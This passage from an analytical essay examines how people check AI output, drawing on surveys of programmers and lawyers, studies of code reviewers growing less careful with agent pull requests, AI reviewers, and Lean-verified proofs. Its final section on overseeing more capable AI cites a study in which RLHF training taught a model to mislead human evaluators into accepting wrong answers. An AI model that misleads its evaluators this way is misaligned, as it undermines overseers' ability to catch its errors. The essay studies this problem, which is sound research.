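This 48%, which is unrelated to Sonar's 48%, is the share of respondents who trust AI output when they *can* easily verify it. It doesn't show whether they then verify it. A programmer might even skip the test because she knows she could run it at any time.

Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers and reports that over 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that jump probably comes from the answers respondents were offered. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI output. A programmer who believes nothing until she has tested it could have been among the 46% in 2025 and the 48% in 2026 without changing her mind.

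Two other results are a little closer to measuring behaviour. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), about 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for an AI to cite its sources, but only 16% visit Stack Overflow more often to check the sources of AI answers. That 16% share has fallen since 2025, though people can check sources elsewhere. About 67% of programmers also use AI to write code in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Some of them may be saving effort by giving AI the work in which they would notice a mistake.

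These findings don't describe programmers in general. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so its regular visitors are more likely to take part.

### What lawyers say

Lawyers also use AI while distrusting it. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* describes a survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruitment firm Paragon Legal, in which 42% had little or no trust in AI-generated legal work and 67% had needed to override or correct it. The remaining third may have had better output, or may have looked less closely and missed errors.

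ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of American attorneys expected law graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated material. LexisNexis' *AI literacy is the new standard. Are you meeting it?* describes a January 2026 survey in which 69% of British lawyers worried that new lawyers lack the skills to verify AI output and check sources. These results loosely fit Bicchieri's distinction, since lawyers believe that their juniors ought to check but are less confident that they do. The fit is loose because the surveys cover different countries, and lacking the skill to check is different from not bothering to. LexisNexis also sells legal research tools, including AI.

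Firms have been slow to teach the skill. According to the D.C. Bar, an industry survey found that 54% of firms have no structured AI training. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers now use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Their most common use is legal research, which is what Schwartz used ChatGPT for in *Mata*.

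LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, based on a mid-2026 survey of 543 British legal professionals, reports that 94% now use AI, and concern about inaccurate output seems to be growing. One might expect that concern to fade if experience with AI made people complacent. But a lawyer can worry about invented cases in general and still approve the brief on her desk at six in the evening without checking it.

### How review gets shallower

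To explain why conscientious people skip checks, Agarwal and colleagues studied what programmers have written about code review in blogs, articles and Reddit threads. They collected 38,709 documents and drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones published in 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. It processed each passage under three sets of instructions, of which one was neutral, one focused on ways AI might damage review and one focused on ways it might help. The researchers then worked through nearly 5,000 labels, largely by hand, and built a diagram of 26 factors joined by 67 links.

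Many of the causes reduce review depth, which is how much attention a reviewer gives a piece of work. Workload reduces it most directly. Suppose a programmer has ten hours a week for reviewing and receives 20 changes. She can spend half an hour on each. If agents raise the number to 60 and she still reviews everything, she has ten minutes for each. She has not decided to lower her standards, and the project's records will still list every change as reviewed. One programmer in the sample wrote that a colleague with 200 AI-written changes to get through is "skimming, not reading".

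Reviewers also check less carefully when code looks polished, as AI code usually does. Agarwal and colleagues call this polish "surface plausibility", and they think a sceptical reviewer can resist it by reading every line as if it might be wrong. Reviewers become more sceptical when they notice that a model gives different answers to the same request. If newer models are more consistent, reviewers may lose this reason for scepticism even if the remaining errors are just as serious.

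Reviewers would face another difficulty even if they had unlimited time. When a colleague writes something odd, the reviewer can ask why. But if an agent writes a function that retries a failed payment three times, the bank may allow three attempts, or three may simply be a common number in the model's training data. The reviewer has to reconstruct a reason that may never have existed, and without one she can't tell whether the code is right. Rules that require contributors to explain changes in their own words, like rust-analyzer's, are meant to ensure that at least one person has thought about the reasons for a change before the review.

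Fatigue is another reason. Teams can cope with more code by spending more of the day on review, but many programmers enjoy writing code and find reviewing it tiring. One felt "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". On this account, motivation falls as review hours rise, so the extra hours add less scrutiny than a manager might expect.

These pressures can reinforce themselves. A programmer who skims a change doesn't learn how that part of the system works, so she is less able to judge the next change to it and more tempted to skim that one too. Agarwal and colleagues call the accumulated gap in understanding "comprehension debt". Someone who writes less code herself may also lose some of the skill that made her a good reviewer. The damage would take time to appear, since a team of experienced programmers can rely on what they already know for months while skimming.

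Checking can also build the skills it requires. Some programmers say that carefully reviewing AI code has taught them to spot subtle bugs. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 700 lawyers, concludes that AI is not eroding their skills. This is only weak evidence that the worry about skills is overdone, because the survey relied on lawyers' own answers, and people are poor judges of a skill they no longer practise.

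The theory also suggests how a rule about checking could backfire. Requiring careful review makes reviewers look harder, particularly if the team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. But requiring it for every change also adds to their workload, which makes reviews shallower. Some programmers therefore favour requiring human approval only for risky changes, such as those to login code, and leaving routine ones to automated checks.

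Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a proposed theory that they have not validated. They know what programmers believe, but they did not measure whether heavier workloads lead to shallower reviews. People are more likely to write about review when it has gone badly or when they have a product to sell, and a language model may have written some of the documents. The sample of 3,100 shows that these explanations are common, but it adds little evidence that they are true, since thousands of programmers may be repeating the same few blog posts. The theory is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure than as an explanation.

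### When skipping the check becomes normal

A whole team can also come to accept less checking without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After gas damaged a ring on a flight in 1981, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Damage on later flights looked less alarming because shuttles had already flown with it and come back. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

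The engineers in her account inspected the boosters, found the damage and followed NASA's procedures, but their idea of an acceptable result gradually changed. Applying the term to unchecked AI output stretches it a little, because the engineers did check, although people in medicine and other fields often use it this way. In all these cases, people depart from a standard, nothing visibly goes wrong, and they treat the lack of harm as evidence that the departure was safe.

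Not having seen a failure can be weak evidence that skipping checks is safe. Suppose an unchecked AI-written change has a 2% chance of causing a failure that somebody notices. A programmer who leaves 20 changes unchecked has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. In a team of six who each do this, about four will see none, and they may well tell the other two that their failures were bad luck.

A spotless record is stronger evidence of reliability when errors are easy to notice. If bad code crashes the program at once, a month without crashes is good evidence that the code works. If a legal brief misdescribes a case, a month without complaints may only mean that the other side didn't check the description either. People will therefore tend to drop the checks for errors that are hardest to notice, and these often include the checks that take the most effort.

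Each skipped check can also weaken the norm for everyone else, because a junior who sees her seniors approve changes in seconds learns that the team doesn't really expect careful checking. Something like this may have happened at the law firm in *LNU*, where nobody enforced the written policy on checking citations, though the Ninth Circuit's opinion doesn't explain why.

Normalized deviance is easy to identify after a disaster but harder to identify beforehand. Whether a check is vital or pointless, a team can skip it, see nothing happen, and stop thinking about it. To tell the difference before a disaster, someone has to find out what the check would have caught, for instance by still running it on a random sample of the work.

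### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Individual reviewers may also become less careful after repeatedly seeing AI output that seems acceptable, an effect called habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in reviews of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. The study covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews between them, and compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

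| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second half |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median hours until the review | 3.9 | 13.5 | First and second half |

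In most of the reviews that didn't approve the change, the reviewer commented without asking for a new version, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. About 52% of the reviewers approved changes more often over time, 28% approved them less often, and 20% did not change. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

The wait could have grown longer even if inattentive reviewers spent less time on each review. The researchers measured the time from the opening of a pull request to its review, which includes time in the queue. Someone could leave a change for 13 hours and then approve it in two minutes. Yu and colleagues suspect that this is roughly what happened, and they think habituation under a growing workload best explains the whole pattern.

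The researchers also checked whether reviewers were becoming more lenient with everybody, using 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, some of them by the same reviewers. In January 2025 the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written changes and 30.7% for agents' changes. By June the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. This counts against general leniency, and against workload as the whole explanation, because tired reviewers should be skimming their colleagues' code too.

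The fall in approvals of human-written code is unexplained. Perhaps programmers had started giving their easy tasks to agents, so the changes they still wrote themselves were harder to approve. The researchers compared monthly totals instead of following individual reviewers, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods.

### Perhaps the agents improved

A simpler explanation for rising approvals is that the code got better. The agents' developers updated them during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code when more of it is good. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and so can't rule this out. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule it out either, since better agents would have produced the same divergence.

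The researchers do have one argument against the explanation that approvals rose because the agents improved. If the agents were improving, approvals should rise over time, whereas habituation should make them rise with the number of agent changes a person has already reviewed. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, using both the date and the person's experience to predict approval. Experience was the better predictor. Its effect was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the effect of the date was close to zero on average.

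This result is less decisive than it sounds, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The median reviewer in the study had written only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating them. A clearer test would compare people who reviewed their first agent changes in January with people who reviewed their first in June. If the June beginners were already more approving, habituation could not explain the difference.

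Yu and colleagues put more weight on the comments. They found that reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote as many as before. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely, and so would not write fewer comments.

The drop in comments is weak evidence of habituation, because better code could explain it just as well. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer will approve more changes and comment less. Approving a change also takes fewer comments than sending it back, whatever the reviewer's state of mind.

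Three months later, some of the same researchers returned to the data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) and confirmed the rise in approvals. They also expected comments to have become vaguer or more repetitive, so they tested 10,104 of them on four measures, including how varied the vocabulary was and how often comments mentioned specific code or asked for action. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of the four measures declined, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers get bored and stop making an effort, although a bored reviewer might also skip most changes and comment properly on the few she reads.

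The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would explain. But the comments changed in different directions for different reviewers, which could reflect the code they were reviewing. A program trained to recognise a reviewer's later comments did only slightly better than one that always guessed "later". The researchers also call the rise in approvals small. Reviewers' approval rates rose by an average of six points, but the standard deviation of the changes was about 25 points.

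### More changes get a review

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to contradict habituation. They examined the full histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had received pull requests from agents. The share of agent pull requests merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady 14% or so for human-written changes. The median time to merge an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, though human-written changes took longer throughout.

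Many projects seem to have tried merging agents' work without review and then decided against it. They also seem to have been selective about what they left unreviewed. Over the whole period, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often makes sense if the aim is to spend time on the code that users run, but a team that relies on tests to catch an agent's mistakes has a good reason to review the tests too.

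Whether these reviews are independent checks depends on who counts as the author. The table covers merged pull requests, averaged across projects over the whole period. The unreviewed shares are higher than the February 2026 figures because the average includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human-written changes |
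|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person was reviewing her own work, and the share drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible, but the second seems closer to the purpose of review. The person who ran the agent didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but if she misunderstood the problem when instructing the agent, she will probably misunderstand it again when reviewing the result.

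### Whether review is getting weaker

Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found, but both can be correct, partly because they cover different periods. The habituation data run from January to July 2025, while the fall in unreviewed merges began around the middle of that year and continued until February 2026. Reviewers may have relaxed during the first wave of agents and become more careful afterwards, perhaps because something had gone wrong.

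The two teams also measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether a merged change had any human review, while Yu and colleagues looked only at reviewed changes and tried to infer how closely people had read them. The share of changes reviewed can rise even as each review gets less thorough. Suppose a project receives 100 agent changes a month, and its maintainers go from reviewing 50 of them for 20 minutes each to reviewing 88 for ten minutes each. They now review more of the changes, but their total review time has fallen from 1,000 minutes a month to 880.

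Wider coverage might even produce what looks like habituation. When a project that used to merge routine changes unread starts to review them, its reviewers see more changes that deserve quick approval. Their approval rates will rise and their comments will become rarer even if they are as careful as ever. The size of agents' changes stayed about the same during the months that Yu and colleagues studied, which is some evidence against this, but a change's size doesn't always show whether it is routine or difficult.

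Agents' changes now get human review about as often as human-written ones, at least in these public projects, but nobody yet knows whether those reviews have become shallower. More data on approvals, comments and waiting times won't settle this, because all three depend on the quality of the code as well as the reviewer's care. Yu and colleagues suggest counting the defects found after a merge, which would help, although it takes months and misses defects that nobody finds.

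A more direct method is to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. A company could do the same with its own code, as long as it removed the faults before release. In an open-source project, the maintainers would have to agree first, since they would do the extra reviewing.

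Yu and colleagues recommend that teams rotate the reviewers of agents' changes and take a second look when someone has approved many in a row. Rotation has a drawback if comprehension debt is real, because a reviewer who keeps moving never gets to know any part of the system well. The second look seems more useful, because a long run of approvals may mean either that the reviewer has stopped reading or that the agent is good, and a colleague can find out which by re-examining some of the approved changes.

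## When the checking is handed to machines

A second review by a colleague takes time, so a team short of reviewers may hand some of the checking to software. Lawyers, editors, programmers and mathematicians use four main kinds of machine check, and a pass means something different for each kind.

| Machine check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference lookup | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
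| Test suite | The code gives the expected results in the chosen cases | Whether those are the right cases and results |
| AI reviewer | Another model reported no fault | Whether that model could have noticed one |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |

### Reference lookups and test suites

A reference lookup would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*, but it also raises false alarms because databases miss some real works. Suppose a program fails to find 2% of real references, and 0.3% of the references sent to a conference are invented, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv. Out of 10,000 references, it would flag 30 invented ones and about 200 real ones. A conference that automatically rejected papers with flagged references would mostly punish innocent authors, so ACL was right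 to have senior organisers confirm each suspected fake.

A test suite is only as good as the cases its developers choose, and *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) describes a field where that choice is severely limited. Ordinary computers can't exactly simulate most quantum circuits with more than a few tens of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, so developers often have no correct answer to compare a large circuit's output with. In the tests of three quantum programming frameworks, 98.9% of the circuits had 20 qubits or fewer, and the median circuit had two. Passing these tests is good evidence that the code works on small circuits, but somebody has to judge whether it will also work on large ones.

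Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to define. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The bill-splitting function that loses a cent has such a bug, because it runs without crashing and gives a plausible answer. A programmer can write a test for the missing cent only after realising that the shares must add up to the bill.

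### AI reviewers

A language model can often work out such a rule from the code and its comments, which makes it useful as a reviewer. Some programmers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues studied go further and argue that teams can leave review to AI reviewers or to the agent that wrote the code.

The case for machine checking is strongest when the AI reports a fault, because somebody can try to reproduce it. Anthropic had an agent write tests for more than 100 popular Python packages, and the agent found a real bug in a function that generates random numbers. Its proposed fix was wrong, and the people who repaired the function traced the error to an unstable calculation. They could use the report without trusting the agent's explanation. When an AI reviewer reports no fault, there is nothing to reproduce. The code may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed something.

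The lawyer in *Noland* used other AI platforms to look for errors in ChatGPT's text but still filed 21 fabricated quotations. A model that doesn't look up the cited opinion can only judge whether a quotation sounds like something a court would write. The fabricated ones did, because a similar model had produced them. The AI checks probably shared the weakness that caused the error. Comparing the quotations with the opinions would have exposed the fabrications.

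A made-up example shows how much shared weaknesses matter. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious mistake, and an AI reviewer misses a fifth of these at random. Then 2% of all changes get through with a mistake, and a second, independent reviewer would cut that to 0.4%. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a misconception the reviewers share with the agent, so they always miss those and still miss a fifth of the rest. Then 6% of all changes get through with a mistake after one review, and 5.2% after two. Adding more reviewers with the same misconception would produce more approvals but could never bring the rate below 5%.

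Models may also favour their own work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work. A model that overrates its own work might still detect a bug in it, but the finding is a good reason not to let the model that wrote a change decide whether that change is better than a colleague's version. Using another company's model should help, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may still make some of the same mistakes.

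*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of a related task, in which AI judges checked AI-written specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and the judges missed a quarter of these failures. An AI reviewer that catches three-quarters of failures is useful, but it isn't enough on its own for code that handles payments.

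### What persuades human reviewers

Human reviewers say they want more from an agent than passing tests. In the October 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. They were less willing to treat test coverage as sufficient. They gave more priority to inspecting the tests, running the code themselves and checking how it fitted the project, and were more likely to rewrite part of the logic as a check.

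Reviewers also wanted to know who would answer for the change. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3% of them when an AI wrote the change and 14.6% when a person did. With human authors, reviewers rely on a track record and familiarity with that part of the code. With agents, they put more weight on the expertise of the person giving the instructions and on whether the change is small. Rahman and colleagues call this an "evidence-ownership problem", because the reviewer needs both evidence that the code works and a person who can defend that evidence.

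Reviewers may not act the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a human or by an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that holds for ordinary review, reviewers are most likely to accept mistakes in complex code, whatever standard of evidence they say they apply to AI.

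### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the strongest case for machine checking, because a computer can check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a suitable language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. A proof in Lean breaks down into steps so basic that a program called the kernel can check each one mechanically. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked whether Lean could check one of his results because the proof was so complicated that he thought he might have missed something (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

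Translating a proof into Lean used to take experts months or years, but AI has made it much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. All were minor and correctable, but authors and referees had presumably missed them. Taylor now checks his own papers this way, and his *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

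The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised another 14, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

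None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This fits OpenAI's warning, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*, that some results without a formal version could have issues. But it is weak evidence that formalisation prevented errors elsewhere, because all three papers were withdrawn over the same error and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better argument for formalisation is that a sign error that breaks a proof will also stop the Lean version from passing.

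### Whether the theorem is the right one

When a proof passes, Lean has established that the theorem written in the code follows from the code's definitions and axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The real theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The faulty version allows all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero then gives a solution, so the statement is false.

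Lean accepts the faulty statement as meaningful but will reject any attempted proof of it, so the mistake will be found. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from Cornish and colleagues, who asked an AI system to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The system's version required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer.

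Estimates of how often AI gets the statement right vary. In one study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, an agent produced graduate-level statements that Lean could process 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the programming problems in a benchmark, while the benchmark's own criterion accepted 81.3%. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates are not comparable. But the gap between the second study's two rates shows that even deciding whether a specification is right takes judgment.

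Nobody had yet made this comparison for all of OpenAI's papers. On 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside the paper could assume that it proves the main result.

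Comparing the two versions can take a lot of reading. To understand Axiom's statement of the classification theorem, someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because the theorem says that a certain list contains every finite simple group. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But if a definition wrongly let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

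Someone also has to run the check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept a false proof. This is less worrying than a wrong formal statement of a theorem, because developers can fix Lean's kernel once for everybody, while each new theorem's formal statement has to be compared with the intended one.

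### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programmers can use the same approach to prove that software has certain properties. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines that experts spent years specifying and verifying. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such proofs are no longer impractical for most real projects.

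Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, but even millions of inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that could corrupt memory.

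Nobody will read those proofs, which would take one person about 90 working years at 1,000 lines an hour. The proof checker has already checked them, but people still have to know what they cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points (the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries) and to a model of one kind of processor running Linux. A library could also pass and still give wrong answers. The bill-splitting function never crashes, so a proof that it can't crash would not reveal the missing cent.

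The project avoids another common weakness because Claude worked on the compiled program, the version that the processor runs. An AI that instead writes its own simplified model of the source code may leave something out. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, describe a team that asked Claude to model a particular database's code. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the database.

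### From reading every line to supplying evidence

These tools are changing what some communities expect of a careful author. The older expectation is that somebody reads everything, as *Noland* requires of lawyers and NetworkManager requires for large machine-generated changes. The newer one is that submitters supply evidence others can check, such as curl's script for reproducing a flaw. Li and colleagues propose making this the standard for quantum software, with contributors providing reproducible evidence for maintainers to review.

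A post on the security firm zkSecurity's blog illustrates the newer expectation. It shows a short specification, which people should read, followed by 20 lines of "cryptic" proof that are there only for Lean to check. The author, who can read such proofs to some extent, suspects that the skill is becoming obsolete.

Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun a test or a proof, so they don't have to take the author's word that she has read the work. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks mathematicians like it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

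But the evidence has to be available. When OpenAI announced a physics result in February 2026 and mentioned a formal proof, a participant in a Lean users' forum complained that the company had not explained what the proof was or what language it was in (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2026). An advisory group of mathematicians has since asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for its October release, but Leech and colleagues counted only ten of the release's proofs that came with their prompts.

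Authors also need to say what the evidence doesn't cover. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says he has learned to resist simplifying the guarantees to reach a larger audience. His company has begun revising its documentation to state them more clearly. The Ethereum Foundation examined the code behind another developer's claim of formal verification and listed what it proved and what it assumed. Both are treating "formally verified" as a label that needs further description, because users can't tell from it which property was proved.

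Automated checking has not replaced manual review. Li and colleagues asked 621 people who work with quantum software how they verify AI-generated code. Respondents could choose both methods, and 79% named manual review, compared with 60% who named automated tests or verification. Lawyers can hand less of their checking to machines, because no program can prove that a precedent supports an argument in the way that Lean can prove a theorem.

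### The objection that nobody understands the work

Work can pass every available check without anyone being able to explain it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say this has already happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A version in the proof assistant Lean leaves little doubt that the solution is correct, but the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They also describe most of the written papers in the October release as impenetrable.

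The seven mathematicians are experts in formalisation and welcome AI's help with it, but they complain that correctness is only part of what a proof is for. Mathematicians also read proofs to find better definitions, connections between fields and ideas they can use elsewhere. A team formalising a result on packing spheres received AI-generated code for it and found it easier to rewrite the proof than to clean up the code. The seven fear that libraries nobody uses would waste millions of dollars and discourage better research.

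Other mathematicians object more strongly. The day after OpenAI's release, a group campaigning to protect mathematics from AI urged colleagues to stop working with the company and to put human understanding first, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the statement. There are also disputes about credit, which a proof checker can't settle. When OpenAI published ten earlier solutions with Lean proofs in August, two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in them, according to Vidmar's *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (2026).

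One reply is that mathematicians already relied on results that no individual understood. *Transformation* says that people used the classification theorem for decades although no human had fully understood its proof. But many people understood parts of that proof and could explain them to one another, whereas there may be nobody who can explain an impenetrable AI proof.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the work. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct can rely on the checked theorem. But a maintainer has to change the code, and a proof about the current version doesn't cover the next one. She could ask an AI to write a new proof after each change, but she would still have to decide whether the old specification describes what users now need, which is difficult if she has never understood the program.

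Some mathematicians are therefore treating explanation as a separate job. Axiom's system produces the Lean proof, and human mathematicians then write an academic explanation to go with it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will fund workshops on understanding major AI results. On this approach, people can accept a theorem before anyone understands it, as long as someone explains it later. Writing that explanation is slow, and a company that has already announced the result has less reason to pay for it.

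## What carries over to the oversight of more capable AI

Plans for keeping advanced AI safe often rely on human oversight, in which people review what a system does and can stop or correct it. Yu and colleagues gave this reliance as a reason to study code reviewers, because habituation would weaken that protection. Programmers, lawyers and researchers already check work from systems that write faster than they do and know more about many subjects. Their habits may show how people will oversee systems that outperform them at nearly everything.

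Whether a checking habit carries over to more capable AI depends on what causes it. Habits that come from the limits of human attention should persist, because better AI doesn't give reviewers more time or patience, but habits that depend on reviewers recognising mistakes may not. Four lessons from the professions seem worth testing: sign-off means little without time to review, people scrutinise output less as it improves, punishing people who admit faults can teach them to hide faults, and checks that produce evidence others can inspect last longer than appeals to be careful.

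### Signing for work nobody had time to read

Hurried approval seems to come largely from the amount of work to check, so more capable AI will probably make it more common. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who spent a quarter of her day checking them would have two hours for about 25 hours of agents' work, or just under five minutes per hour.

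The amount of AI work to check has probably grown since. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive models. The amount of work to check may therefore not have quadrupled.

Hurried approval in a law firm can let a bad brief through, but in AI development it may also help train a model whose errors are harder to spot. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge work that a model produced before or after this training. The model had not become better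 at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often after training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 points for programs.

Someone with too much work to check could sign for a procedure instead of each piece. A finance director signs the accounts without adding up every receipt because she relies on controls and auditors. Someone responsible for a thousand agents could similarly sign for what they can access, which monitors watch them and what a random sample of their work showed. But the law firm in *LNU* had a written policy on checking citations that nobody enforced, so the person signing still needs time to find out whether the procedure works.

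### Fewer errors, and fewer of them caught

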